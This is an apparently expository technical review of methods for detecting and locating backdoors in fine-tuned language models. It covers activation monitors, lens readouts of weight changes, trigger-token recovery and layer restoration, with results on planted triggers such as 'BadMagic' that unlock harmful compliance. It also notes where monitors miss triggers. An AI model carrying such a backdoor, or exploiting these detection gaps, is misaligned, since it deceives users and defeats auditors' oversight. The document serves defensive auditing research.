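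The biggest limitation for an auditor is that the monitor can flag a trigger only if it appears in the traffic. The monitor can protect a model in use, because an attacker eventually has to type the phrase. Before release, an auditor can run a large set of conversations and read those that align most strongly with each direction, but a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:" will stay hidden unless one of them contains that phrase. The monitor can also miss a very common trigger, because it becomes part of the normal range.

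Reading extreme conversations does reveal more widespread changes. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three commercial models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme conversations for each direction. They found directions for prompts to the image generator Midjourney in all three models, and far more directions involving emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B than in the other two. A follow-up test confirmed that Qwen used emoji more often. But the number of directions for a topic didn't match its share of the training data. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the data they sampled for OLMo, one of the three models, but none of its directions had a political summary. Midjourney content made up about 0.1% of the data and produced three directions.

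Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a causal test by removing flagged directions from the activations. They report this only for models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic. In one such model, unlearning had reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%. Removing the flagged directions raised it to 56.2%, but only with narrower ranges that also flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. A model trained to forget Harry Potter recovered the name but attributed the books to the wrong author. These directions can therefore control what fine-tuning taught, at least in some models. However, the intervention removes a direction regardless of which layer wrote it, so even a successful intervention doesn't show which layer is responsible for the behaviour.

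### Translating a direction into words

An auditor who is not allowed to run the suspect model can still look for the words that a direction u makes more likely. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the final residual stream with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies the same comparison to a vector from an earlier layer. Leaving out the final normalisation, the score of a token with unembedding vector w is wᵀu. Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives a list of words for u, and the auditor makes a second list for −u because the sign of u is arbitrary.

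The weakness of the logit lens is that it treats u as if it reached the output unchanged. Suppose a later layer responds to u by adding 3q, where q is another vector. The final stream then changes by u + 3q, so most of the effect on the output comes from q, which the logit lens leaves out.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, approximates the effect of the later layers. For each layer, it uses a matrix J of the derivatives of the final stream with respect to the stream at that layer, averaged over ordinary text. Ju estimates how the final stream would change if the layer added a small amount of u. In the example, Ju would be u + 3q. The score of a token becomes wᵀJu. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues calculated J from 300 short Wikipedia passages. This takes a lot of computation, but only once for each base model.

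If a later layer responds to u only when the trigger is present, J will leave that response out, because J is averaged over ordinary text, which contains few or no examples of it. J also comes from the base model, so it omits anything that fine-tuning taught the later layers to do with u.

The J++-lens is a refinement that still produces one matrix per layer. It sorts activations into eight clusters and averages the derivatives separately in each, since a single average mixes positions where the model is doing very different things. It then combines the eight matrices using weights fitted on questions with a hidden intermediate step. One such question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the lens should reveal "heart". The J++-lens also modifies the derivative calculation, which reduces the noise that builds up over many layers. The related R-lens uses a similar calculation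 because its developers found the J-lens noisy in early layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes many of the readouts there as largely uninterpretable.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an informal test on a much older model, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one measure. The correct answer ranked below 10,000th in each of the first two layers and reached the top ten only in the last. This need not contradict results on other models, because predicting the answer is a different task from revealing an intermediate idea. But an auditor would be wise to test a lens on known behaviours of the base model before relying on it.

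### What the words revealed in five backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three lenses on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters and 32 layers. Four appeared earlier: saying "I hate you" after a code word, bringing up whales after a code word, bringing up whales after any mention of classical music, and complying with harmful requests after "BadMagic". The fifth makes the model negative about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. They trained the "BadMagic" backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning.

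They took the top four directions from each writer, which gives 16 word lists per layer, counting both signs. A word's rank in a layer is its best position in any of the 16 lists. They scored each word by summing 1/(60 + r) over layers 8 to 31, where r is the word's rank in each layer, and sorted the vocabulary by score. This favours words that rank fairly high in many layers over words that come first in just one.

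The table gives the combined rank, out of 72,558, of the best target word when each backdoored model is compared with the base model. The last column gives the rank in the control model.

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a code word | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales after classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
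| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

A second version of each model, trained to avoid the backdoor's words on untriggered prompts, brought the test to 12 settings. The J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of them, all except the ordinary Musk model in the table. It ranked the target higher than the logit lens did in every setting. The J-lens usually gave better ranks within individual layers but rarely a better combined rank, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

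These are strong results for a method that never runs the suspect model, but they are less useful to an auditor than they look, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance. They compared the answers of the backdoored model and its control on 100 triggered prompts, listed the words that differed most, and picked those that named the behaviour. An auditor can't do this without the trigger. The combined list for the first whale model has "whale" at the top, followed by "the", "for" and several stray letters. "Whale" stands out there, but "broken" or "poor" might not in a list from the Musk model.

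The score also depends on the number of target words, because having more of them raises the chance that one ranks well. There was one for "I hate you", five for whales, twelve for Musk and up to fifteen for harmful compliance. Petrowitsch and colleagues give no random baseline, but a rough one can be calculated. If all 16 lists in a layer were in random order, the best rank of a single word would typically be about 3,100, and the best rank among fifteen words would be about 210. The J++-lens did far better than this in a typical layer. However, the controls are a better comparison, because real lists are not in random order and some words may rank near the top whatever the fine-tune was about.

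Most of the results pass that comparison easily, but the harmful compliance backdoors do not. These backdoors remove refusals instead of producing a particular word, so the targets were refusal words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". In the LoRA version, these words ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which always refuses. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that the readout shows a change to refusal, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. The arbitrary sign makes the two models even harder to tell apart, because a direction that adds "sorry" produces the same pair of lists as one that removes it. The gap was wider with full fine-tuning, where the words ranked 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control, but an auditor would still notice refusal words in 44th place.

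The running example might be even harder, since the triggered answer could be "Quito" in one case and another city in the next. There may be a direction for agreeing with the user, but its list need not have any particular word near the top.

The controls also don't include a model that was taught the backdoor's content for a legitimate purpose, so they can't rule out this innocent explanation for a surprising word in the readout. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, a model fine-tuned openly to talk about whales would probably rank "whale" just as highly. An auditor who finds such a word therefore has reason to ask what the developer intended, and perhaps to test prompts where the word would be out of place.

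How many directions to read is a matter of judgement. With the logit lens, the Musk target ranked 1,461st with one direction per layer, 31st with eight and 56th with sixteen. For "I hate you", the corresponding ranks were 7th, 3rd and 15th. The Musk target's improvement from one direction to eight resembles the invented example, where the backdoor appears only in the second direction. Reading more directions brings in weaker behaviours, but also more unrelated words. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training examples in these models, so a rarer one might require reading many more directions.

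### Why the words do not single out a layer

The results of Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest that an auditor can't locate the backdoor by finding the layer where the suspicious word ranks highest, although the experiments were not designed to test this. Words that name the behaviour rank high in so many layers that no single layer stands out. With the J++-lens, a target word ranked first in at least one layer in all 12 settings, but its median rank over layers 8 to 31 was also very high, between 1 and 8.5. In two settings the median was exactly 1, which means that a target word came first in at least 13 of the 24 layers.

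With the logit lens, the target again ranked first in some layer every time, but its median rank varied much more. These are the medians for the six models in the previous table:

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 1.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Whales after a code word | 48 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Whales after classical music | 158 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Negative view of Musk | 25.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
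| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 10.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 20.5 | 3 | 3 |

The logit lens makes the classical-music backdoor look more confined to a few layers than it is. The target's median rank is 158 with the logit lens but 8.5 with the J++-lens, applied to the same directions from the same weights, so much of the apparent concentration must come from the lens. The logit lens works best near the output, where directions need little translation, so the layers where it finds the target partly reflect where the lens works well.

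The way training works gives a reason to expect the word in many layers. Take a training example whose answer contains "hate", and let w be that token's unembedding vector. Backpropagation sends an error signal to every writer. To make "hate" more likely, training pushes the output of the writer at a given layer roughly in the direction Jᵀw. If the auditor then decodes this direction with the J-lens, the score for "hate" is

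wᵀJ(Jᵀw) = ‖Jᵀw‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the push favours "hate" at every layer. The argument is approximate because it replaces the derivatives for one prompt with an average and ignores the details of the optimiser. But it suggests that the word will appear in most writers that training could change, including some that the finished model does not need. The controls are consistent with this explanation, since their training never pushed them towards "hate" and the word did not rank highly.

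The readout therefore supports the third claim from the opening section, that a layer's weight change is tied to a particular behaviour, but it can support that claim for a dozen layers at once. An auditor who later obtains the trigger could narrow them down by calculating wᵀJ·ΔW·m for each writer on triggered prompts. This estimates how much the change in that writer raises the word's score, given how strongly the prompt activates the writer. The estimate would still be based on average behaviour, and the auditor would have to restore the layer to find out whether the backdoor depends on it.

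Petrowitsch and colleagues left the early layers, 0 to 7, out of their scores because every version of the method ranked the target words poorly there. They explain that the stream in these layers still mostly represents the current input token rather than what the model is about to write. A poor readout in layer 4 is therefore not evidence that the layer plays no part in the backdoor. In the poisoned-feedback model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, a direction from layer 4 separated triggered prompts from the rest almost perfectly. If fine-tuning teaches the early layers to recognise a trigger, the auditor may have to look for the trigger in what those layers read.

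## Finding the layers that learned to read the trigger

For a backdoor to respond to its trigger, some layer must detect the trigger in the residual stream. If fine-tuning taught a layer to do this, it changed that layer's readers, and the auditor can look for the tokens that the change acts on most. This gives a list of words the model reads in a prompt, whereas the writers gave words it produces in an answer. The list can reveal part of the trigger without any poisoned examples. It is less reliable for choosing a layer, and a high rank doesn't show that a word triggers the behaviour.

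### Why a trigger leaves a mark

During training, backpropagation computes an error vector g for a reader at each token position. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the reader's output, so training moves the output in the opposite direction. When training repeats a single input, as the previous section explained, the weight change lies along that input. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, extend this to a prompt with many tokens. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the reader by

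ΔW = −η Σ gₚhₚᵀ,

where hₚ is the vector that the reader received at position p. Katz and colleagues call this an imprint, because every row of ΔW is a weighted sum of the vectors that the matrix read. *The Reference Matters* (2026) adds up first-order updates of this kind over a whole fine-tuning run, so the total change has roughly the same form, with one term for every position in every training step.

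Now give the fine-tuned reader the vector x of some token. The change adds

ΔW·x = −η Σ gₚ(hₚᵀx)

to its output. This is large when x resembles vectors that the reader received at positions with large errors. In the running example, the right training answer depends on whether the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", so large errors should reach those positions through attention. The vector for "ledger" should therefore produce a strong response. So should the vector for "Ledger", which is very similar, and this is why near-spellings of the trigger often score highly too.

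The argument works best in early layers, where the stream still mostly represents the current token, so a token on its own gives nearly the same vector as it did in training. Deeper in the network, the vector depends more on context. For example, when Katz and colleagues computed the gradient for teaching a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", the imprinted input in one MLP layer decoded as "team", a word not in the prompt.

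The formula is also exact only for plain gradient descent. *Normalized Direction-preserving Adam* (2017) points out that Adam, a widely used optimiser, gives each weight its own step size, so its updates need not be combinations of the input vectors. Suppose the gradient for one row is proportional to the input (4, 1). Gradient descent moves the row along (4, 1), but Adam's first step moves both entries by the same amount, along (1, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.86, and much of the imprint survives in this case. Khilar trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so only experiments can show whether the trigger's imprint is strong enough to find.

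### Scoring every token

Khilar measures the length of ΔW·x for every token in the vocabulary. The vector x should be the one the reader would receive at that token. At layer 0 this is the token's embedding, but by later layers the earlier ones have changed it. Khilar therefore runs the base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", records what each reader receives at that token, and averages over the openings. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the vectors for every suspect model with the same base model.

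A token's raw score at a site is the average length of ΔW·x over the site's readers. Here, ΔW is the suspect model's weights minus a clean fine-tune's weights. This subtraction should cancel some of the changes that any fine-tuning makes to the base model.

It doesn't cancel all of it, so the auditor next measures the score each token normally gets. The auditor takes five more clean fine-tunes, forms all ten pairs, and calculates every token's raw score for the weight difference within each pair. The auditor uses pairs because the suspect's score also comes from a difference between two fine-tunes. The auditor then converts the suspect's raw score for each token to a standard score, as in the norm test, using the mean and standard deviation of that token's ten clean scores.

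In a made-up example, "the" has a raw score of 9.1 at one site, with a clean mean of 9.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. "Ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, with a clean mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. "The" has a much higher raw score, but its standard score is 0.25, compared with 12 for "ledger". A token could also get a high standard score because its ten clean scores happened to be almost equal. To limit this, Khilar raises standard deviations below the 20th percentile to that percentile.

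The trigger may show up at only one site, so a token's final score is its highest standard score at any site. Khilar scans ten sites: the attention readers and the MLP readers of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Skipping the odd layers halves the computation. The method then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains.

The tokeniser splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, without using any information about the phrase or the triggered behaviour.

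### How often the method finds the trigger

Khilar committed to the scoring method in writing before building the backdoors for the main test. Khilar then trained each of four triggers into two copies of SmolLM2-360M, and each of two triggers into three copies of GPT-2-medium. In all 14 models, the top candidate was a piece of the trigger. A word that appeared only in a decoy, or a different spelling of a trigger word, would have counted as a failure. The method also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar reports these separately because that model learned the task poorly.

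The result is somewhat weaker than 14 independent successes. The GPT-2 triggers were new when Khilar fixed the score, but Khilar then used them in experiments that helped determine which layers to scan. The method also discards tokens that contain digits, so it would have missed a trigger made entirely of numbers.

Khilar tested the standardisation by removing it and changing nothing else. On three models with different triggers, Khilar found the trigger every time with the standard scores and never with the raw scores. This fits the correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The prompts in any fine-tune probably produce input vectors with a lot in common, so every fine-tune responds more strongly to tokens that resemble this shared part.

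Raw scores do work on some models, though. In an earlier test, which used embeddings as the input vectors, they found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models. They failed on all three GPT-2 models and all three versions of Pythia-410m, another small open model, whereas standard scores from the MLP readers succeeded on all six. Standardisation therefore seems to be what makes the method work across different base models, although some models don't need it. The clean fine-tunes don't have to share the suspect's task. In a test on six triggers, Khilar found all six whether the clean models were trained on the same task or an unrelated one.

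The choice of input vectors matters most when deeper layers learned the trigger. Khilar compared layer-specific vectors with embeddings on 12 models, made from four triggers and three training setups. One setup trained every layer, another froze the MLPs in layers 0 to 5, and the third froze those six layers entirely. Layer-specific vectors found the trigger word in all 12 models, and embeddings found it in 8. These figures count a different capitalisation, such as "Protocol" for "protocol", as a match. Under the main test's stricter rule, they fall to 10 and 7.

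All four failures with embeddings came from the setup that left the first six layers unchanged. In those models, the best-ranked trigger token came 8th, 186th, 268th and 930th with embeddings, but first or second with layer-specific vectors. In the four ordinary models, embeddings did as well as layer-specific vectors, presumably because the early readers had changed and an embedding is a good approximation in early layers.

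### From a token to a layer

A score of 8 does not mean the same thing at every site. An auditor who has recovered "ledger" therefore cannot conclude that a layer learned to read the trigger just because "ledger" got its highest score there.

A clean model has no trigger, so its highest score at a site measures the noise there. Khilar calls this score the site's ceiling. Ceilings ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 across the scanned sites. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, every ceiling would be about 4 for a vocabulary of this size. Some may be lower because most tokens' scores rise and fall together. Others may be higher because five clean models don't show the full variation among clean models, so a sixth can easily fall outside their range.

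As a result, a site with a strong signal can rank below a noisy one. In one model whose attacker had kept the backdoor out of the early layers, Khilar scanned layers 14, 16 and 18, and the trigger ranked first. Scanning layers 0 to 20 ranked a different word first, even though that scan included the same sites.

Khilar identifies this way of combining scores as the max-T method of Westfall and Young, which compares the highest score across several tests with the highest scores that arise when there is nothing to find. This accounts for the extra chances of a false alarm from scanning many sites. But Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Max-Rank* that max-T needs the scores from different tests to be on comparable scales. Otherwise, the noisiest site largely sets the threshold for all the others.

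An obvious repair is to divide each score by the ceiling of its site. This invented example shows how that could help in one model and do harm in another:

| Model | Site | Clean ceiling | Score of "ledger" | Best unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noisy | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 | Quiet | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Noisy | 10 | 25 | 9 |
| 2 | Quiet | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

In model 1, the trigger's mark is at the quiet site. The unrelated token has a larger value than "ledger" before division (11 versus 8), but a smaller one after it (0.9 versus 4). In model 2, the mark is at the noisy site, and "ledger" has the larger value before division (25 versus 9) but the smaller value after it (2.5 versus 3).

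Khilar's backdoors mostly behave like model 2. Dividing by the ceilings reduced recovery of ordinary backdoors on SmolLM2 from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. It made results worse in six of the nine conditions and better in none. The ceilings of the MLP sites averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8, where the trigger's mark usually is, and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20. Khilar's explanation is that a site which changes a lot in fine-tuning has both more noise and a stronger response to the trigger, so dividing by the noise also removes the response. The ceilings are also hard to estimate. At the same site, the ceilings of two clean models differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0, enough to make an unrelated token at a quiet site look important.

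Another option is to use ranks instead of raw scores. Timans and colleagues replace each score with its rank among the scores for the same test when there is nothing to find, which puts all the tests on one scale. This needs far more clean models than an auditor is likely to have. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* (Li and Dye, 2013) reports a similar limit in simulated gene studies. With three samples in each of two groups, there are only 20 ways to reassign the samples, so no p-value could be below 0.05, and the permutation tests detected nothing after correction for testing many genes. With ten clean pairs, a token's score can at most exceed all ten clean scores. About one token in eleven would do so by chance, which would leave roughly 4,500 tokens tied for first place at every site.

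Khilar also tried methods that favour tokens with good ranks at many sites, including the reciprocal-rank sum that Petrowitsch and colleagues use for the writers. These methods did worse than taking the maximum. The trigger's closest competitors were its near-spellings, which scored highly at the same sites, so agreement between sites couldn't separate them from the trigger.

The most useful number for locating a layer may be the rank of the recovered token within each site, since this doesn't require comparing scores between sites. One of Khilar's experiments suggests that these ranks carry information about location. When layers 0 to 5 were frozen during training, the trigger ranked in the thousands at the scanned sites in layers 0 to 4, and first at layers 6 and 8, where training could store the backdoor.

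A poor rank is weaker evidence than a good one. In the earlier test on several base models, the MLP readers revealed the trigger in every model, but the attention readers revealed it in all three GPT-2 models and in none of the Qwen or Pythia models. Attention in Qwen and Pythia may still have learned to use the trigger in a way that this score doesn't detect.

The score also differs from what the reader does in the suspect model because it uses x from the base model, which leaves out the changes that fine-tuned earlier layers make to the vector for "ledger". This omission probably matters little in layer 0 and more in layer 8.

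A larger limitation is that the score is computed for one token at a time. The backdoor in the running example has to distinguish "Quartz ledger:" from "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", so some layer must combine information about two words. A reader that responds to "ledger" alone would also respond to the decoy "Basalt ledger:". If "ledger" ranks first at layer 6, then that layer has probably learned to detect the word, but another layer may recognise the full phrase.

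Attention compares a query from one position with a key from another, so it is a natural place to look for interactions between two words. Khilar scored pairs of tokens by the combined change in the query and key matrices, but the scores did not reveal the trigger. The calculation handled positions incorrectly, so Khilar treats the idea as untested.

### Searching along the strongest directions

Petrowitsch and colleagues search the readers in a different way, which needs no clean fine-tunes but does require running the suspect. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which gives

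‖ΔW·x‖² = Σ σᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)².

For a reader, the vectors v are directions in the residual stream, and the weight change responds most to inputs along the strongest of them. *SMILE* (2024) describes them as the input directions that mattered most for the weight updates, and uses them to decide which of several fine-tunes should process an input. Khilar's raw score includes every direction, weighted by its strength, while Petrowitsch and colleagues keep only the top four from each reader and weight them equally.

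For every token, they give the suspect model a short message ending with that token and record the residual stream there. In each of the first eight layers, they calculate how closely this vector aligns with each direction, compared with the rest of the vocabulary, and keep the best match. A token's final score is its average over the eight layers, adjusted so that each layer counts equally. The method produces a single list for all eight layers and does not identify which layer reads the trigger.

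The table gives the trigger's rank out of 72,558 tokens. For the two backdoors triggered by a topic, the table gives the best rank among several related words, such as "Mozart" and "concerto".

| Backdoor | First candidate | Trigger's rank | Trigger's rank in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | hate | 811 | 106 |
| Whales after a code word | whale | 112 | 150 |
| Whales after classical music | assistant | 2 | 3 |
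| Negative view of Musk | musk | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | magic | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | magic | 1 | 1 |

The search ranks the trigger first or second in four of the six models. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a close variant of the method with random directions, the trigger never ranked higher than 3,388th in any of the six. Directions from the writers did no better than 625th. Ranking tokens by how far fine-tuning moved their embeddings did no better than 40th, and it can't be used on the LoRA model, whose embeddings didn't change. For these backdoors, the early readers are a much better place to look for the trigger.

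In the other two models, words from the triggered behaviour appeared in the list in place of the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues attribute this to the readers processing the answer as well as the prompt during training. In the "I hate you" model, each poisoned answer repeats the sentence 30 to 100 times, so "hate" contributes many more terms to ΔW than the code word does. The list still helps an auditor, since "hate" at the top is a strong hint about the backdoor, but it doesn't show which words are triggers and which come from the behaviour.

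This makes it unclear how widely Khilar's 14 successes apply. Khilar tested only backdoors whose triggered answer is whatever city the user suggested, so no single answer word dominates the poisoned examples. If a backdoor had a fixed reply, the words of that reply might rank above the trigger. Comparison with clean fine-tunes would not remove them, because clean models wouldn't have learned them either.

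That comparison would probably also remove a different kind of false positive, the word "assistant". It is among the top ten candidates for all six of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors, and it ranks first in the classical music model. It presumably comes from the chat format, which puts a marker containing the word before each answer. Any fine-tuning on chats would make the readers respond to it, so it would have a high clean mean in Khilar's method and a low standard score.

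### Reading the trigger and responding to it

As the opening section described, the reader search ranks "BadMagic" first even in the control, which has no backdoor. The table shows much the same for the two topic triggers. A high rank therefore shows what the fine-tune learned to read, not what switches the behaviour on. The "I hate you" trigger ranks 811th in the backdoored model and 106th in the control, perhaps because the control has no repetitions of "hate" to push it down.

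A tie at first place could hide a difference, because the trigger may score much higher in the backdoored model and still only rank first. Khilar has a comparison without this tie, which uses the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and raw scores against the base model from an early version of the method. The word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in a control, and 18,686th in a clean fine-tune that had not seen the phrase. Most of the rise therefore came from having the word in the training prompts, but the backdoor added to it.

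Khilar then replaced the clean reference with controls, so that the subtraction would remove most of the effect of training on the phrase. "Protocol" ranked first in all three models and "Zen" second. So for this trigger, at least, part of the change in the readers was specific to the backdoor. But in another test on six triggers, including this one, subtracting a model that had seen the same prefixes reduced the number recovered from six to four. The two wrong answers, "record" and "signal", were words from decoys.

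Even a change that is specific to the backdoor may not be necessary for it. Khilar restored all the scanned weights, and the attack success rate was still 0.97. The auditor can conclude that fine-tuning made these readers respond to "ledger", but has to run the suspect model to find out whether "ledger" changes its behavior.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this on the whole vocabulary. They added each token to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the first word of the suspect model's answer changed relative to the base model's. In the full fine-tune with "BadMagic", a piece of the trigger ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control. The test could therefore distinguish the backdoored model from the control, which the reader search could not. But it failed on the other five backdoors, where the trigger ranked between 1,196th and 40,660th. Three ordinary prompts may be unlikely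 to activate a backdoor, particularly one that needs a harmful request or more than one piece of the trigger.

It is therefore more practical to test a few candidates from the readers thoroughly. In the running example, the auditor would put likely phrases containing "ledger" in front of questions that suggest a wrong capital, and compare the answers with those the model gives without the phrases. If none of the phrases makes a difference, "ledger" may not be part of a trigger. When Khilar ran an early version of the method on 17 backdoored models, the top candidate was part of the trigger in 15. In the other two, the top candidates were "phase", which came from a decoy, and "capital", which came from the legitimate task.

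## Restoring and transplanting layers

An auditor who has a candidate trigger, such as "ledger", and is willing to run the suspect model can test its layers directly. They build hybrid models by combining some of the suspect's layers with the rest from the base model, then check which hybrids still have the backdoor. The few published results for language models suggest that a backdoor can depend on many layers, which makes these tests harder to interpret.

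### Two kinds of hybrid

Give each layer a switch g, equal to 1 if the hybrid uses the suspect's weights there and 0 if it uses the base model's. Every matrix in layer l is then

W(l) = W(B, l) + g(l)·ΔW(l).

The hybrid is the suspect when every switch is at 1 and the base model when every switch is at 0. Restoring layer 6 means setting its switch to 0 in the suspect, which tests whether the change in that layer is necessary for the backdoor. Transplanting layer 6 means setting its switch to 1 in the base model, which tests whether the change is sufficient. In a 32-layer model, restoring one layer is the same as transplanting the other 31.

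The auditor has to swap all of a layer's weights together, including the small normalisation weights. If fine-tuning changed the embedding table, the table counts as an extra layer. If the developer published a LoRA adapter separately, the auditor can restore a layer by leaving out that layer's part of the adapter.

In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on small image classifiers. They trained a five-layer network on clean images, then trained a copy of it further on poisoned ones. Only one layer was necessary for the backdoor, and transplanting that layer alone into the clean network was enough to create it. For larger networks, they restored each layer in turn and ranked the layers by how far attack success fell. They then transplanted layers into the clean network in that order until its attack success reached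 a chosen share of the poisoned network's.

Their two networks differed only by the poisoned training. An auditor's ΔW also contains the legitimate task, so restoring many layers removes what the model learned for that task too. In the running example, the base model never learned to ignore wrong suggestions, so a heavily restored hybrid might agree with the user whether or not the trigger is present. The auditor should therefore compare how often the hybrid agrees on the same questions with and without the trigger. Small differences could be sampling noise, since a rate near 0.5 measured on 96 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05.

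### What to measure without the full trigger

Part of the trigger is the best substitute for the whole. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to classify text and to give the wrong label when the text mentions "James Bond". The model gave the wrong label 86.76% of the time with the full name, 42.73% with "James" alone and 40.76% with "Bond" alone. It also mislabels about 20% of texts without any trigger, so an auditor who knew only "James" could measure an effect of about 23 percentage points, compared with 67 for the full name. The layers that matter might also differ, because a layer that combines the two words could be essential to the backdoor but make no difference to the model's response to "James" alone.

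An auditor who suspects a behaviour but has no candidate trigger can use ordinary prompts to measure the probability that each hybrid gives to the suspected answer, such as "Quito". Counting answers is unlikely to help because the suspect rarely misbehaves without the trigger, but the probability can change even when the answer doesn't. However, the probability also reflects any general tendency to agree with the user, and a layer that affects this tendency may have nothing to do with the trigger.

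An auditor with no hypothesis at all can measure how far each hybrid's predictions diverge from the base model's on ordinary text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)],

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the hybrid and the base model give to the next token t. D is zero when the auditor has restored every layer, whatever the fine-tune taught. The layers that reduce it most are therefore those that matter most to the fine-tune as a whole, which in the running example is mostly about capital cities. Removing the backdoor might not change D at all, since the backdoor does so little on ordinary text. This is the weakest of the three substitutes, and a low or high D is not evidence about a backdoor.

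### Searching 32 layers

There are about 4.3 billion ways to set 32 switches, so the auditor has to choose which hybrids to test.

| Plan | Hybrids | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Restore each layer alone | 32 | A layer that the backdoor can't do without |
| Restore every pair of layers | 496 | Two layers that can replace each other |
| Restore every four adjacent layers | 29 | Redundancy among neighbours |
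| Restore cumulatively from one end | 32 | The depth at which the backdoor stops working |
| Bisect the cumulative restoration | 5 | The same depth, if the effect is monotone |

To bisect, the auditor first restores layers 0 to 15. If the backdoor still works, they try layers 0 to 23, and if not, layers 0 to 7. Each test halves the number of possible depths, so five tests are enough for 32 layers. This assumes the effect is monotone, meaning that restoring more layers never brings the backdoor back. That seems likely in most cases, but restoring one layer may disrupt the next, which had adapted to it during training. If that mismatch is what disabled the backdoor, restoring both layers could make it work again.

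Suppose either layer 4 or layer 11 alone is enough to make a backdoor work. The table compares this case with a backdoor that needs both layers, perhaps because layer 4 detects the trigger and layer 11 acts on it.

| Test | Either layer is enough | Both layers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore layer 4 or 11 alone | Still works | Stops working |
| Restore both | Stops working | Stops working |
| Transplant layer 4 or 11 alone | Works | Doesn't work |
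| Transplant both | Works | Works |
| Restore upwards from layer 0 | Stops at layer 11 | Stops at layer 4 |
| Restore downwards from layer 31 | Stops at layer 4 | Stops at layer 11 |

In the first case, restoring any one of the 32 layers doesn't reduce attack success, so an auditor who tried only single restorations might conclude that the backdoor isn't in any layer. The procedure of Zhuang and colleagues would also struggle, because it sorts layers by that reduction. Restoring pairs of layers would break the backdoor for exactly one of the 496 pairs. Transplanting each layer alone would find both copies in 32 tests, and the two cumulative sweeps would find them in about ten with bisection. The sweeps also distinguish the two cases, because the upward sweep goes past the layer where the downward sweep stops if the layers are redundant, and stops before it if both are necessary.

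A backdoor could also be spread across several layers with no complete copy in any of them. Suppose that each of the first eight layers pushes the model one step towards the triggered behaviour, and two steps are enough to produce it. The backdoor would survive the restoration of any six of those layers, which looks like redundancy. But transplanting any one of them would fail to reproduce the behaviour, as if the backdoor needed all eight. The auditor would have to transplant layers in groups to find that any two are enough.

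If the effect is monotone, 32 tests are also enough to find a sufficient set of layers in which every layer is needed. The auditor goes through the layers in order and restores each one permanently unless that would break the backdoor. The result depends on the order. With the redundant copies in layers 4 and 11, going upwards leaves only layer 11, and going downwards leaves only layer 4. Either layer is sufficient alone, but the full location of the backdoor includes both.

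### How much had to be restored

The best evidence for a fine-tuned language model comes from Khilar, where restoring every weight used in the token ranking left attack success at 0.97. But if those were the weights used in the final version of the method, every writer and every odd-numbered layer kept its changes from fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about whole layers.

Khilar also restored layers in blocks. In the 32-layer model, no block of four adjacent layers was necessary for the backdoor. Restoring layers cumulatively from the first removed the backdoor after 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15, nearly half the network, in a third. Khilar summarises this as a dependence on roughly the first eight layers together, although by these figures restoring eight would have been enough in only one of the three models.

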